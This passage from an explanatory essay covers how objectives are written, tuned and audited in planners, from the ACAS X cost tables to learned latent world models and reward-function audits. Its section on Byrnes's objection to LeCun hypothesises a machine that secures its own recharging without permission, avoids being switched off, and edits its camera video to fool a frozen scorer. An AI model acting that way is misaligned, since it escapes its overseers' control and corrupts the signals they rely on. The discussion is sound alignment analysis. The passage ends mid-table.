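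In a million simulated head-on encounters, the prototype had 3 near mid-air collisions and TCAS had 169. The prototype also issued about 30% fewer alerts. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos emphasize that they built these encounters as a stress test, so the figures don't predict performance in real airspace.

### Uncertainty in flight

The table assumes the state is known, but the aircraft's sensors are noisy. Once a second, ACAS X updates its belief about the positions and speeds of both aircraft, which it stores as a set of weighted samples. It looks up the expected cost of each advisory for every sample, averages these costs using the weights, and picks the advisory with the lowest average.

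The QMDP shortcut assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the next step. Collision avoidance seems well suited to it, because the sensors provide new readings every second whatever the pilot does. Planning for only the most likely state would be more dangerous, because if the aircraft were slightly more likely to be safe than unsafe, the planner would plan as if there were no danger.

### Turning the costs up and down

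Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos varied the alert cost from 0 to 1, kept the other costs fixed and plotted the safety of each resulting system against its alert rate. An engineer can use this curve to choose the alert cost that gives the fewest alerts at the required level of safety.

The development team later did this on a larger scale. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of tuning in fifteen months. In each round, the team simulated millions of encounters from a model of US airspace and replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued alerts. Over the nine rounds, they also examined hundreds of encounters by hand. They then ranked the faults and changed the costs that seemed responsible.

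In the first round, ACAS X reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter, it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for reversals and made it infinite for every reversal after the first. By the ninth round, ACAS X reversed its advice about two-thirds less often than TCAS.

In the first three rounds, ACAS X issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more disruptive alerts, which order a climb or a descent. The team raised the general penalty for alerts and added one that grows with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the advised one. The system then replaced many orders to climb or descend with milder advice, such as levelling off. In the final round, it issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS, and the simulated risk of collision was 59% lower. It strengthened its alerts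 6% more often, because it now started with the mildest advice that looked safe and sometimes had to issue stronger advice afterward.

Some faults came from the world model. In tests that Kochenderfer and colleagues reported in 2012, ACAS X issued 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because the model used for the optimisation didn't include such approaches. The developers addressed this with a variant called ACAS Xo, which has its own table for these approaches.

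### From tables to neural networks

For ACAS Xu, the variant for large unmanned aircraft, the table grew to more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for avionics hardware. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the table's costs in roughly a thousandth of the space. An approximation error matters most when it changes which advisory has the lowest cost, so they designed the training to preserve the ranking of advisories.

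Testing such a network on samples can miss a dangerous input between them. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues instead used a solver that either proves a property for every input in a stated range or finds an input that violates it. They applied it to a prototype of 45 networks and proved that nearly all of them never rank "clear of conflict" first when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. The solver found a violation of another property. Reading the original costs could not have revealed this error, because it was introduced when the network replaced the table.

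### Where ACAS X stands in 2026

The FAA has approved a technical standard for ACAS X faster than operators have adopted the system. The standard covers ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS, and ACAS Xo. It took effect in February 2020, according to an undated FAA presentation that was online by May 2025. The agency stopped accepting new applications under the TCAS standard in March 2022. The presentation lists no certifications for the new system. AVweb's *FAA Advisory Circular Opens The Door For TCAS Upgrade* reports that ACAS X is not mandatory and should come into use over the next few years.

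In January 2026, a member of the US House of Representatives introduced the *Next-Gen Collision Avoidance Act*. The bill would require the FAA to write a deployment plan covering any research, testing and standards work still needed for certification. Unmanned Airspace reports that FAA equipment standards effective from 26 February 2026 include radar functions designed to support ACAS Xu, which is for unmanned aircraft.

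ACAS Xa suppresses its alerts below certain altitudes, and the costs don't control this behaviour. Another bill would have the FAA study whether those altitudes could be lower, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026). Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos had suggested handling low flight through the objective, by including height above ground in the state and setting a large penalty for telling a pilot to descend near the terrain.

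### How to read the cost table

Taken literally, the system's objectives express preferences that presumably nobody at the FAA or Lincoln Laboratory holds. In the prototype's table, a near mid-air collision is as bad as 100 alerts, and 10,000 seconds (less than three hours) of flying without an alert is enough to make up for it. The infinite penalty that the team added later implies that the system should accept any risk of collision to avoid reversing twice.

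The numbers make sense as settings for a particular solver and model. Too many alerts disrupt traffic, push aircraft towards third parties and lead pilots to ignore the system. The prototype's model covers only 40 seconds and two aircraft, so it can't predict these harms, and the alert cost stands in for them. The reversal cost also makes up for something the model leaves out. Pilots may find reversals confusing, but the prototype models only how late and how strongly they respond. QMDP also assumes that the sensors will soon reveal the exact state, so it may underestimate how often noise will force a reversal. A solver that anticipated the noise might need a lower reversal cost, and might withhold advice it should give if the cost stayed the same.

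The table still shows that collisions matter far more than alerts and that, in the prototype, a reversal is slightly worse than a strengthening. But the 1 in the first row only sets the unit, and the developers chose the other numbers to make the simulated aircraft behave acceptably. Their actual priorities are easier to find in their test criteria, which put safety first and required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure.

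## When the world model is learned

The designers of ACAS X could write down how aircraft climb and how slowly pilots react. Nobody can write such a model for a robot that watches a cluttered table through a camera, so engineers train neural networks to make the predictions. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers called a latent. A predictor takes a latent and an action and estimates the next latent. The planner then searches among latents instead of images.

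In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) train both networks together on recorded images and actions, without rewards or task descriptions. If the training loss included only the prediction error, the encoder could give every image the same latent, which would be easy to predict but useless. The researchers therefore add a second term that spreads the latents out. The model has 15 million parameters, and a single graphics processor can train it in a few hours.

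### Planning towards a photograph

A user tells such a system what to do by giving it a picture of the result, such as a T-shaped block in the right place on a table. LeWorldModel's planner then works as follows:

1. Encode the current camera image and the goal picture. Each becomes a latent of 192 numbers.
2. Draw 300 random action sequences, each 25 time steps long.
3. Roll each sequence forward with the predictor, five time steps at a time, feeding every predicted latent back in.
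4. Score each sequence by the squared distance between its last predicted latent and the goal's latent, ‖ẑ − z_goal‖².
5. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost and draw 300 new ones from a distribution fitted to them. Repeat from step 3, for up to 30 rounds.
6. Execute the resulting plan, take a new image and start again.

Steps 2 to 5 are the cross-entropy method, a general search technique. On the block task, it scores up to 9,000 sequences per decision, and planning takes less than a second. LeWorldModel's planner executes all 25 time steps of its plan before taking a new image, while many other planners execute only the first part.

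In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) train only the predictor and use an encoder that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of images. Their planner moved the block to its goal in 90% of 50 trials and a simulated robot arm to its goal in 92%. With object shapes that were missing from the training data, it succeeded in 34%, still the best result among the models compared. LeWorldModel plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It did better on the block and arm tasks, slightly worse on a 3D cube task, and worse on a simple navigation task.

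*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the method to a real robot arm. The encoder learned from 22 million videos and images, and the predictor from less than 62 hours of video of an arm at work. The encoder turns each image into a latent of about 360,000 numbers. The planner again minimises the distance to a goal picture, but executes only the first action before it replans. The paper reports that the arm could reach, grasp, and pick up and place objects in places that the training videos did not show.

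Most of these tasks are short. In three of LeWorldModel's four test environments, the goal was a frame from 25 time steps after the starting frame in the same recorded run, so it was known to be reachable.

### Who writes the score

A person writes the one-line distance formula in step 4, but the formula compares latents, and nobody chose what those numbers represent.

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that accurate prediction does not determine which of two goals is closer. Suppose goal A is 1 unit from the current latent along the first coordinate, and goal B is 2 units away along the second. Stretching the first coordinate by a factor of 10 in both the encoder and the predictor leaves the model's predictions exactly as accurate, but B is now closer, because A is 10 units away and B is still 2.

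Distance can mislead in practice too. In the navigation task, a dot has to pass through a door to reach a target in the next room. When the dot is just across the wall from the target, the picture looks almost like the goal, but the dot still has a long way to go. When Sommer and Schilling used the cross-entropy method to minimize latent distance in LeWorldModel, it succeeded in 84% of their 25-step tasks and 13% of their 100-step tasks. They then replaced the distance with a critic, a network trained on recorded runs to estimate how many steps remain. Success rose to 100% on the short tasks and 73% on the long ones. On a second world model, the critic helped only with the short tasks.

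The critic often guides the planner better than the distance formula does, but it is even less of a hand-written objective. The same is true of the reward head that Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) use instead of a goal picture in *JEPA-TTT*. They start with a task score between 0 and 1 that depends on the physical state, such as the block's position. The planner has only latents, so it cannot compute this score directly. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute the score for many recorded images and train a small network to reproduce it from the latents. The planner maximises the network's output. It is therefore searching with a fitted copy of a hand-written objective, and reading the original does not show where the copy is wrong.

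A goal picture has a different weakness in that it fixes details the user may not care about, such as where the robot's arm ends up. Yet LeWorldModel's cost depends only on the last predicted latent, so a plan that slams the block against the table's edge on the way has no higher cost than a gentle one that reaches the same end state.

### What the model leaves out

Anyone could see from the list of state variables that the office robot's states did not record how long mail had waited. A latent has no such list, so researchers train small networks, called probes, to extract a particular quantity from it.

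In LeWorldModel's cube task, a probe recovered the position of the robot's hand almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.998 between the estimated and true values. For the hand's angle, the correlation was only 0.213. DINO-WM's latents gave 0.917 for the same angle, but none of the three models compared encoded the cube's orientation well. If an engineer wanted the cube set down with its label facing forwards, a reward head would have little information about orientation to learn from, however many labelled examples the engineer provided.

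These models are designed to ignore irrelevant and unpredictable details, which Yann LeCun, who co-wrote both papers, counts as an advantage in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University (LeCun, 2026). But training without a task cannot show which details will matter to a later user. It tends to keep those that help predict the next latent.

When engineers replace the model, a utility function defined on the old model's states may also have no clear meaning in the new one. Peter de Blanc called this problem an ontological crisis in 2011. Engineers can still use a goal picture, because the new encoder can encode it again. But they have to fit a new reward head, using the original score or new labels, because the 192 numbers from a retrained encoder mean something different. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by freezing the encoder and updating only the predictor.

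De Blanc considered the harder case in which only the old utility function, defined on the old states, is left. He suggested looking for a mapping between the two models that makes their predictions agree as closely as possible, and using it to transfer the utilities. But a mapping can produce good agreement and may still be wrong. In a symmetrical building, a mapping that swaps left and right fits as well as the correct one, but a robot using it would deliver the mail to the wrong end.

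### Plans that the model overrates

The optimiser's curse, the tendency of the highest estimate to be too high, is harder to avoid when the world model is learned. More simulations reduce sampling noise, but they don't correct errors in the model, and a longer search encounters more of those errors. Suppose the model badly overrates one action sequence in a thousand. A planner that tries ten sequences has about a 1% chance of trying an overrated one, but a planner that tries 9,000 will almost certainly try several, and they may well have the best scores.

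Zhang and colleagues show how this can happen when the world changes after training. They trained LeWorldModel in four simulated environments and then altered the dynamics, for example by rotating the direction in which a command moves the robot. In one example for each environment, the planner ranked two plans. The old model gave plan A the higher predicted score, but plan B did better when both were carried out. After the predictor had learned from new experience, the planner ranked B first, although the reward head had not changed.

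Across eight such changes, 500 episodes of further training reduced the prediction error by 83% on average. The average task score, using the best result for each change, rose from 0.267 to 0.678. The reward head stayed frozen, so all of this gain came from better predictions, which shows that freezing the objective does not guarantee stable behaviour.

In *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace much of the damage to prediction error that is the same whichever action the robot takes. They repeatedly reset a simulator to the same state, tried nine different actions from it, and compared the model's predictions with the results. The part of the error shared by all nine actions made up 43% to 79% of the total, depending on the object the robot had to push.

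A shared error might seem harmless, because it shifts all predictions equally. But the planner compares those predictions with a goal that has not shifted. If z is the latent that an action would really produce, b the shared error and g the goal, then

‖(z + b) − g‖ = ‖z − (g − b)‖

so the planner aims for g − b. As a rough picture, suppose the model places every outcome 2 cm too far to the right. The planner then leaves the block 2 cm to the left of the target, where the model shows it exactly in place. This error in the world model has the same effect as an edit to the objective.

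The frozen model succeeded in 49% of trials with a familiar shape and 25% with an unfamiliar one. Updating the predictor after every step raised success by about 28 percentage points. Adding only the shared part of that update to the frozen model's predictions recovered 91% of the gain. But when Niu and colleagues reused a correction from the previous episode, success fell below the frozen model's, so moving the goal once and leaving it there could not fix the problem.

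One precaution is to keep the search close to the training data, where the model has had something to learn from. Sommer and Schilling do this by limiting each action to a fixed number of standard deviations from the recorded ones. The limit also rules out good plans that need actions far from those in the recordings.

### Models trained with the task in view

The models described so far learned without a task. Other designers reason that a model only needs to predict what affects the rewards. Christopher Grimm and colleagues made this precise in 2020 by defining value equivalence. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions, if a Bellman backup using any of those policies on any of those functions gives the same result under both models. A model can leave out more when these sets are smaller.

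For example, if the office robot's rewards concern only mail, and the tidiness of the lab does not affect its movements, the model can leave out the five grades of tidiness. This cuts the 400 states to 80 without making its plans for mail worse. But if someone later adds a reward for a tidy lab, the model cannot predict that reward. The old objective shaped what the model contains, even though the objective is in a separate file.

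A learned world model can depend on rewards. TD-MPC2, a planner, normally uses rewards to learn its latents. When Zhou and colleagues trained it without rewards, it failed every trial on four tasks. They attribute its poor latents to the missing reward signal.

Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, go further and put the goal itself into the model's training loss. While the system is in use, they update the predictor after each step to minimise

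loss = prediction error + α × planning cost

The prediction error covers the last few transitions the system has observed. The planning cost, weighted by α, is the average distance to the goal over the planner's simulated sequences. The planner lowers this cost by choosing better actions, while the update changes the model so that the same actions appear to end closer to the goal.

This breaks the separation between beliefs and objective in the POMDP's formula for updating beliefs, which contains no reward. Mete and colleagues call their method optimistic. The optimism helps because a model that learns only from the actions it has led the planner to take can stay wrong about all the others. If it wrongly predicts that pushing a block from the left will fail, the planner never pushes from the left, so no observation corrects the mistake. An optimistic model leads the planner to try the push,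 which either works or provides the missing data by failing. Kumar and Becker proposed the same remedy for control systems in 1982.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that LeWorldModel solved within 30 rounds of planning. The altered images are blurred, darkened or otherwise distorted.

| Task | Frozen model | Updated on prediction error only | Optimistic update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block, normal images | 80.0 | 88.8 | 92.0 |
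| Pushing a block, altered images | 58.5 | 62.4 | 68.5 |
| Reaching with an arm, normal images | 98.4 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Reaching with an arm, altered images | 52.8 | 60.3 | 70.8 |
| Two rooms, normal images | 93.6 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| Two rooms, altered images | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 |

Optimism helped in the first two tasks but did slight harm in the third, and Mete and colleagues do not explain the harm. In two tests, they also reversed the sign of the planning term to make the model pessimistic. Success then fell below the level reached when the model was updated on prediction error alone, so the direction of the bias matters.

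In these simulations, a failed attempt only wastes time. In the tiger problem, an optimistic model would understate the chance of meeting the tiger, and the error would be revealed when the program opened the wrong door. Mete and colleagues restore the original model after each task, so the bias does not build up. But during a task, the model's predictions depend on the goal, so a model that tests as accurate under one goal may be inaccurate under another.

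### LeCun's cost module

LeCun has argued for years that planners of this kind are the way to build capable machines and to keep them under control. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a complete architecture, including a cost module with two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and turns the current state, or a predicted one, into a single number that LeCun compares to discomfort. The critic is trainable and estimates the intrinsic cost of later states, so it serves as a learned leaf estimate.

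For a robot, the paper suggests that the intrinsic cost should rise with overheating, excessive force or a low battery. It might also reward curiosity and the company of humans, and make human pain unpleasant to the robot. To prevent a drift towards bad behaviour, the intrinsic cost "must be immutable and not subject to learning". A separate configurator may still modulate it to produce different behaviour at different times.

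In the April 2026 lecture, LeCun presents a simpler version. The planner searches for actions that achieve a task objective, and guardrail objectives add safety constraints. When a plan has several steps, the guardrails score every predicted state and the task objective scores the last one. A hierarchical example divides a trip from New York to Paris into smaller goals, such as getting to the airport, with guardrails at each level. The text of the slides does not mention hunger, pain or curiosity, and it mentions the critic once, as something to adjust when a plan does not turn out as predicted.

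The slides describe the systems planned at AMI Labs, where LeCun now works, as "controllable and safe". LeCun says that systems built on language models go straight from a situation to an action, whereas the planner can act only after predicting the consequences and scoring them against stated objectives. Whoever writes those objectives should therefore be able to control what the machine does. The slides call the guardrails both constraints and costs, so it is unclear whether a large enough gain on the task can outweigh them.

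### Byrnes's objection

Steve Byrnes, who works full-time on the motivations of such systems, replied to the 2022 paper in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable machines, but argues that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost and that LeCun's suggestions would probably make things worse.

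Suppose a capable machine is driven by hunger, pain and curiosity. If hunger makes it want to keep its battery charged, and it predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to make sure it can recharge itself without their permission. The same reasoning applies to avoiding pain and finding new things to explore. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different aims all give a machine reasons to gain power and avoid being switched off.

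The social drives are harder to write as code. Byrnes guesses at a method, though he admits that LeCun may have had something else in mind. People would watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame on whether the people nearby are happy, whether someone is praising the robot, and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers would then train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and put it in the cost module.

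Byrnes sees two possible problems. First, the ratings may leave out what matters. People strapped to beds on a permanent heroin drip might look happy, praise the machine and show no pain, so even a perfectly accurate network would give the scene a high score. Second, the network may be inaccurate on scenes unlike those in its training data. If it scores videos of happy people highly, the machine might start editing its own videos and find odd textures that score higher than any real scene. Freezing the network does not help, because it preserves the errors.

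The critic has a similar problem. It learned from costs that the machine has experienced, but it has to judge untried plans. A capable planner considers a huge range of plans and picks the one with the lowest estimated cost, so it is likely to find any plan that the critic wrongly rates as excellent. In the experiments with block-pushing planners, search does favour errors in the model, which supports this part of the argument. The experiments do not test whether such a machine would seek power.

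Byrnes anticipates three replies. The first is to leave out hunger, pain and curiosity. He responds that a machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and that useful aims, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentives. The second is that people have these drives and still make good colleagues. He points out that people also have a drive to be kind for its own sake, and that nobody knows how to write that drive as code. The third is that a vision paper can leave details for later. Byrnes compares the project to breeding a new intelligent species, and thinks this detail would have to come first.

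LeCun's 2026 version suggests a stronger reply. A planner that has one task and looks 25 time steps ahead has no reason to secure its electricity supply for next month, because its search does not reach that far. This seems right for today's systems. But LeCun wants machines that plan long sequences of actions, and preventing interruptions becomes more useful as plans get longer.

Guardrails also don't need a learned scorer when a sensor measures the danger directly, because an engineer can write a limit on force or temperature by hand. But the planner still has to apply that limit to predicted latents, which may not contain the force or temperature. In LeWorldModel's cube task, for instance, a probe recovered the speed of the robot's joints with a correlation of only 0.386. A separate check on the real sensor can stop the robot when the prediction was wrong, though only once the force or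 temperature is already rising. Hand-written limits of this kind can't cover whether people nearby are content, because no sensor measures that.

Learning from mistakes can improve the system's world model and critic, but nothing in the architecture corrects the intrinsic cost. The world model improves because the system observes what follows each action. The critic can improve because the intrinsic cost eventually arrives and shows whether the critic's estimate was right, provided the mistake was not fatal. But if the intrinsic cost is low for a bad situation, the system observes the low cost it predicted and has no error to learn from.

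## Auditing the objective

The planner can't detect a mistake in its own objective, so a person has to. This auditor might be a colleague of the designer, a customer or a regulator. The auditor can read an objective that is a separate module, rather than mostly having to infer a purpose from behavior, as with a network that maps situations directly to actions.

### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that such inferences are worth very little without further assumptions. Their subject is human behaviour, but the proof covers any policy. They treat a planner p as a function that takes a reward function R and outputs a policy, and ask which pairs (p, R) could have produced the policy that an observer sees. The answer is that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable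 planner. Three odd pairs always work:

- a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs the observed policy, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

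Suppose a robot delivers mail all day. The obvious explanation is that it has a reward for delivering mail and a competent planner, but a penalty for delivering mail and a planner that seeks out penalties would produce the same behaviour. Watching the robot in more buildings wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both would fit there too. Whichever reward function the observer chooses, maximising it might lose at least half as much as the worst possible mistake.

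Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help the observer. Each odd pair of planner and reward takes only a few more lines to describe than the policy, so these pairs are among the simplest available. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the sensible explanation also gives an explanation of about the same length, but with the opposite aims. The argument assumes the descriptions are written in a reasonable language, and nobody has precisely defined "reasonable".

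An auditor with access to the program can read both the planner p and the reward R, so the problem disappears. The auditor needs to read both because a value of −100 for a crash is a penalty only if the planner maximises. The ACAS X solver minimises, so its table gives a collision a cost of +1.

### Reading the probabilities too

A planner multiplies rewards by probabilities, and different pairs of numbers can have the same product. Suppose a robot can take a short cut past a glass cabinet. If the penalty for breaking the glass is 100 and the world model gives a 0.01 chance of breaking it, the expected penalty is 1. If the penalty is 10 and the chance is 0.1, the expected penalty is also 1. In both cases, the robot takes a detour if the penalty for the detour is less than 1 and refuses it if the penalty is more. The robot's choices therefore don't show which pair of numbers the planner used.

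Further observation may not help if rewards can depend on the hidden state, which decision theorists call state-dependent utility. Take any positive number k(s) for each state. Multiply the belief in s by k(s), divide the rewards in s by k(s), and let Z be the sum that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The expected reward of action a is then

Σₛ [k(s) b(s) / Z] · [R(s, a) / k(s)] = ρ(b, a) / Z

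A change in a planner's beliefs can offset a change in its rewards, so that every action's score changes by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. In the tiger problem, suppose we raise the starting belief that the tiger is on the left from 1/2 to 2/3 and halve all the rewards that apply when it is there. The penalty for meeting a tiger on the left drops to 50. Because the tiger never moves, the two changes still cancel after every sound, and the program listens and opens doors exactly as before. An auditor who read only the rewards would expect it to take more risks with the left door, but it treats the two doors alike.

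The usual way to measure beliefs from choices is to offer bets and assume that the prize is worth the same in every state, but the choices don't confirm that assumption.

An auditor must read the probabilities as well as the rewards. A company could make its robot take more risks by cutting the penalty for broken glass from 100 to 10, or by cutting the modelled chance of breakage from 0.1 to 0.01. Either edit lowers the expected penalty for the short cut from 10 to 1, but a review of the objective module would catch only the first. The second is at least a claim about the world, which the auditor can check against records of past trips. When the world model is a neural network, there is no table of probabilities to read, so the auditor has to test the network's predictions one situation at a time.

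### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* how much an auditor can find with simple tests. They reviewed 19 publications on cars that learn to drive by reinforcement learning and chose ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a drive, so the reviewers got the missing details by writing to the papers' authors. They note that designing a reward function for a learner is the same problem as writing a cost function for a planner.

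One proposed audit of a reward function has eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the function has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What the auditor looks for | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | rewards for a style of driving instead of its results | 13 of 19 publications, and arguably 2 more |
| Preference order | two drives that people and the function rank differently | 7 of 9 functions rank a crash above staying parked |
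| Risk tolerance | the crash risk at which driving and staying parked score the same | all 9 functions accept far too much risk |
| Loopholes | bad behaviour that the reward encourages | no blatant cases |
| Missing attributes | results that matter but don't count | passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | one result that counts twice | a collision penalty plus a penalty for repair costs |
| Trial and error | numbers tuned until the learner behaves well | all 8 papers whose authors explained their process |
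| Incomplete description | settings missing from the publication | 9 of 10 papers |

The shaping rewards encouraged cars to stay near the middle of the lane, overtake, avoid changing lanes or steer straight. Each of these is usually good driving, but not always. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the ten papers in the close study used shaping. None separated the shaping from the rewards for results or discussed whether it was safe, as potential-based shaping would have been. Someone reading such a function can't tell which numbers reflect what the designers wanted and which are hints to the learner. Knox and colleagues recommend writing two functions and reporting the score under each.

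The second check compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. The calculation was possible for nine of the ten functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score. This can easily happen when a function rewards progress. With one point per metre and a 100-point penalty for a crash, a car that crashes after 500 metres scores 400, while a parked car scores 0.

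The 2025 paper *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* asks a stakeholder to compare possible results, then measures how well the reward function agrees with the answers. It warns that this measurement can mislead designers if the answers don't reflect what the stakeholder believes.

### How much risk a function accepts

The two functions that passed the second check failed the third, which tests trade-offs between gambles. Suppose a crash scores −100, staying put 0 and a successful trip +10. If the trip succeeds with probability p, driving scores higher when

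10p − 100(1 − p) > 0

which means p > 100/110, or about 91%. The function therefore favours driving even if one trip in 12 ends in a crash. In general, if the three scores are A for a crash, B for staying put and C for success, the indifference point is

p = (B − A) / (C − A)

Knox and colleagues convert the indifference point into kilometres per crash, which people understand more easily. In the example, the indifference point is ten successful trips for each crash. If a trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, the car covers 105 km per crash. To require a million kilometres per crash with the same reward for success, the designer would have to set the crash penalty at about a million.

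None of the nine functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The reviewers estimated that driver's crash rate by multiplying the rate for the age group by 37. Even under the strictest function, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that would be acceptable. The reviewers call these comparisons very rough, and the standard shouldn't apply to one of the nine, which came from a racing game. But the gap is so large that the estimates could be far off without changing the conclusion.

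One argument for a low crash penalty is that a learner drives badly at first, and if the penalty is too high, it may correctly conclude that it should never move. The reviewers answer that designers could start with a reasonably good policy, or raise the penalty gradually and treat the low initial value as temporary shaping. The argument applies less to planners, because a planner can crash in its world model without damaging anything. Passing this test shows that the function expresses an acceptable attitude to risk, but the planner may still not act on it, because its random samples may contain no crashes.

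The auditor still needs a figure for acceptable risk. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger values a trip at $20, a death should then weigh 580,000 times as much as a completed trip. People may dispute the $11.6 million, but they know what it represents, which is not true of a weight of 0.4.

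### How experts write bad rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom said they had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. The researchers then watched 30 people do it. Most were graduate students, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research.

The task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The program was hungry on every step unless it had just eaten, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. It became thirsty with probability 0.1 per step and stayed thirsty until it drank. The aim was to be hungry on as few steps as possible. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

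Even with only four numbers to choose, 53% wrote a function that failed to express the task for at least one arrangement of food and water. The test used value iteration, which computes a near-optimal policy from the world model instead of learning one by trial. The failures therefore came from the functions, and a better planner would only have followed them more closely.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and should earn 1, that being both is worst and should earn −1, and that being hungry but not thirsty is better than the reverse. The four numbers were sensible ratings of the situations, but the best policy under them was to drink forever. Being hungry but not thirsty earned 0.3, which the program could collect on every step by standing at the water and drinking. If the food was nine steps away, the program had a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before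 reaching it.

Of the participants, 83% described choosing rewards by how good each situation is, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. An auditor can catch the error of ignoring the total by calculating what the program would earn by staying in one place. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.3 per step adds up to as much as 30.

The study also found that people fit reward functions to the algorithm they happen to be using. Of 22 participants who tried several functions and ended with one that worked in the easier arrangements, 15 had rejected a function that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained learners on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the results. The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of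 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order.

The figures come from one game with limited training time, so they may not apply to planners. The effect probably does, since the simulated birds described earlier also needed different rewards for different planning horizons. The auditor should therefore ask which solver and settings the designers used when they chose the numbers.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward function, a learner trains on it, and the language model revises the code after seeing the results. Most of these functions are weighted sums, and later revisions mostly adjust the weights. The best method in the comparison ranks candidates by a benchmark's own hand-written score, so somebody still has to check that score.

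### Comparing two objectives

An auditor often has two versions of an objective, such as the ones before and after an edit, or a hand-written function and a network trained to copy it. Subtracting one version's rewards from the other's is a poor way to tell whether they favor the same policies. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the numbers greatly but leaves the best policy the same. Two functions whose rewards are tiny, equal in size and opposite in sign are almost equal numerically, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

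Comparing two reward functions by solving for the policy each one produces is slow and can miss a serious fault. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who likes state A best, then B, then C. A function that ranks them A, C, B correctly sends the program to A. But if A later becomes unreachable, the program goes to C, the user's last choice.

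Their alternative, EPIC, compares the functions directly. It first removes anything that potential-based shaping could have added, by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the auditor chooses. This subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′. If a designer had added a potential to either state, these averages would contain the same potential and cancel it. The last term removes any constant. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for functions that differ only in shaping and scale, and 1 for exact opposites.

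Calculating the distance requires neither a policy nor transition probabilities. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the loss from optimising the wrong function, whatever the world model. But the limit includes a factor K, which depends on how well the chosen transitions cover those that the best policies use. For the office robot's 400 states and evenly spread transitions, K could be as large as 160,000 times the number of actions, so the guarantee is of little use unless the distance is almost zero.

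Another weakness is that EPIC's limit grows with the size of the reward numbers, which can be large even when the best and worst policies have nearly the same value. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, whose co-authors include Gleave, fix this by using the transition probabilities. One version of their method picks a reference policy π and scores every action by how much better or worse it is than following π:

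c(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV_π(s′) ] − V_π(s)

The auditor scales the scores from each function to the same overall size and measures the distance between them. For example, suppose the delivery robot in the corridor is at square 4, one step from its goal, and the reference policy is to walk forward.

| Objective | Deliver now | Step back first, then walk forward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
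| True reward | 9.00 | 6.17 | −2.83 |
| Potential-based bonus | 1.00 | −1.83 | −2.83 |
| Bonus of 4 per forward move | 13.00 | 13.58 | +0.58 |

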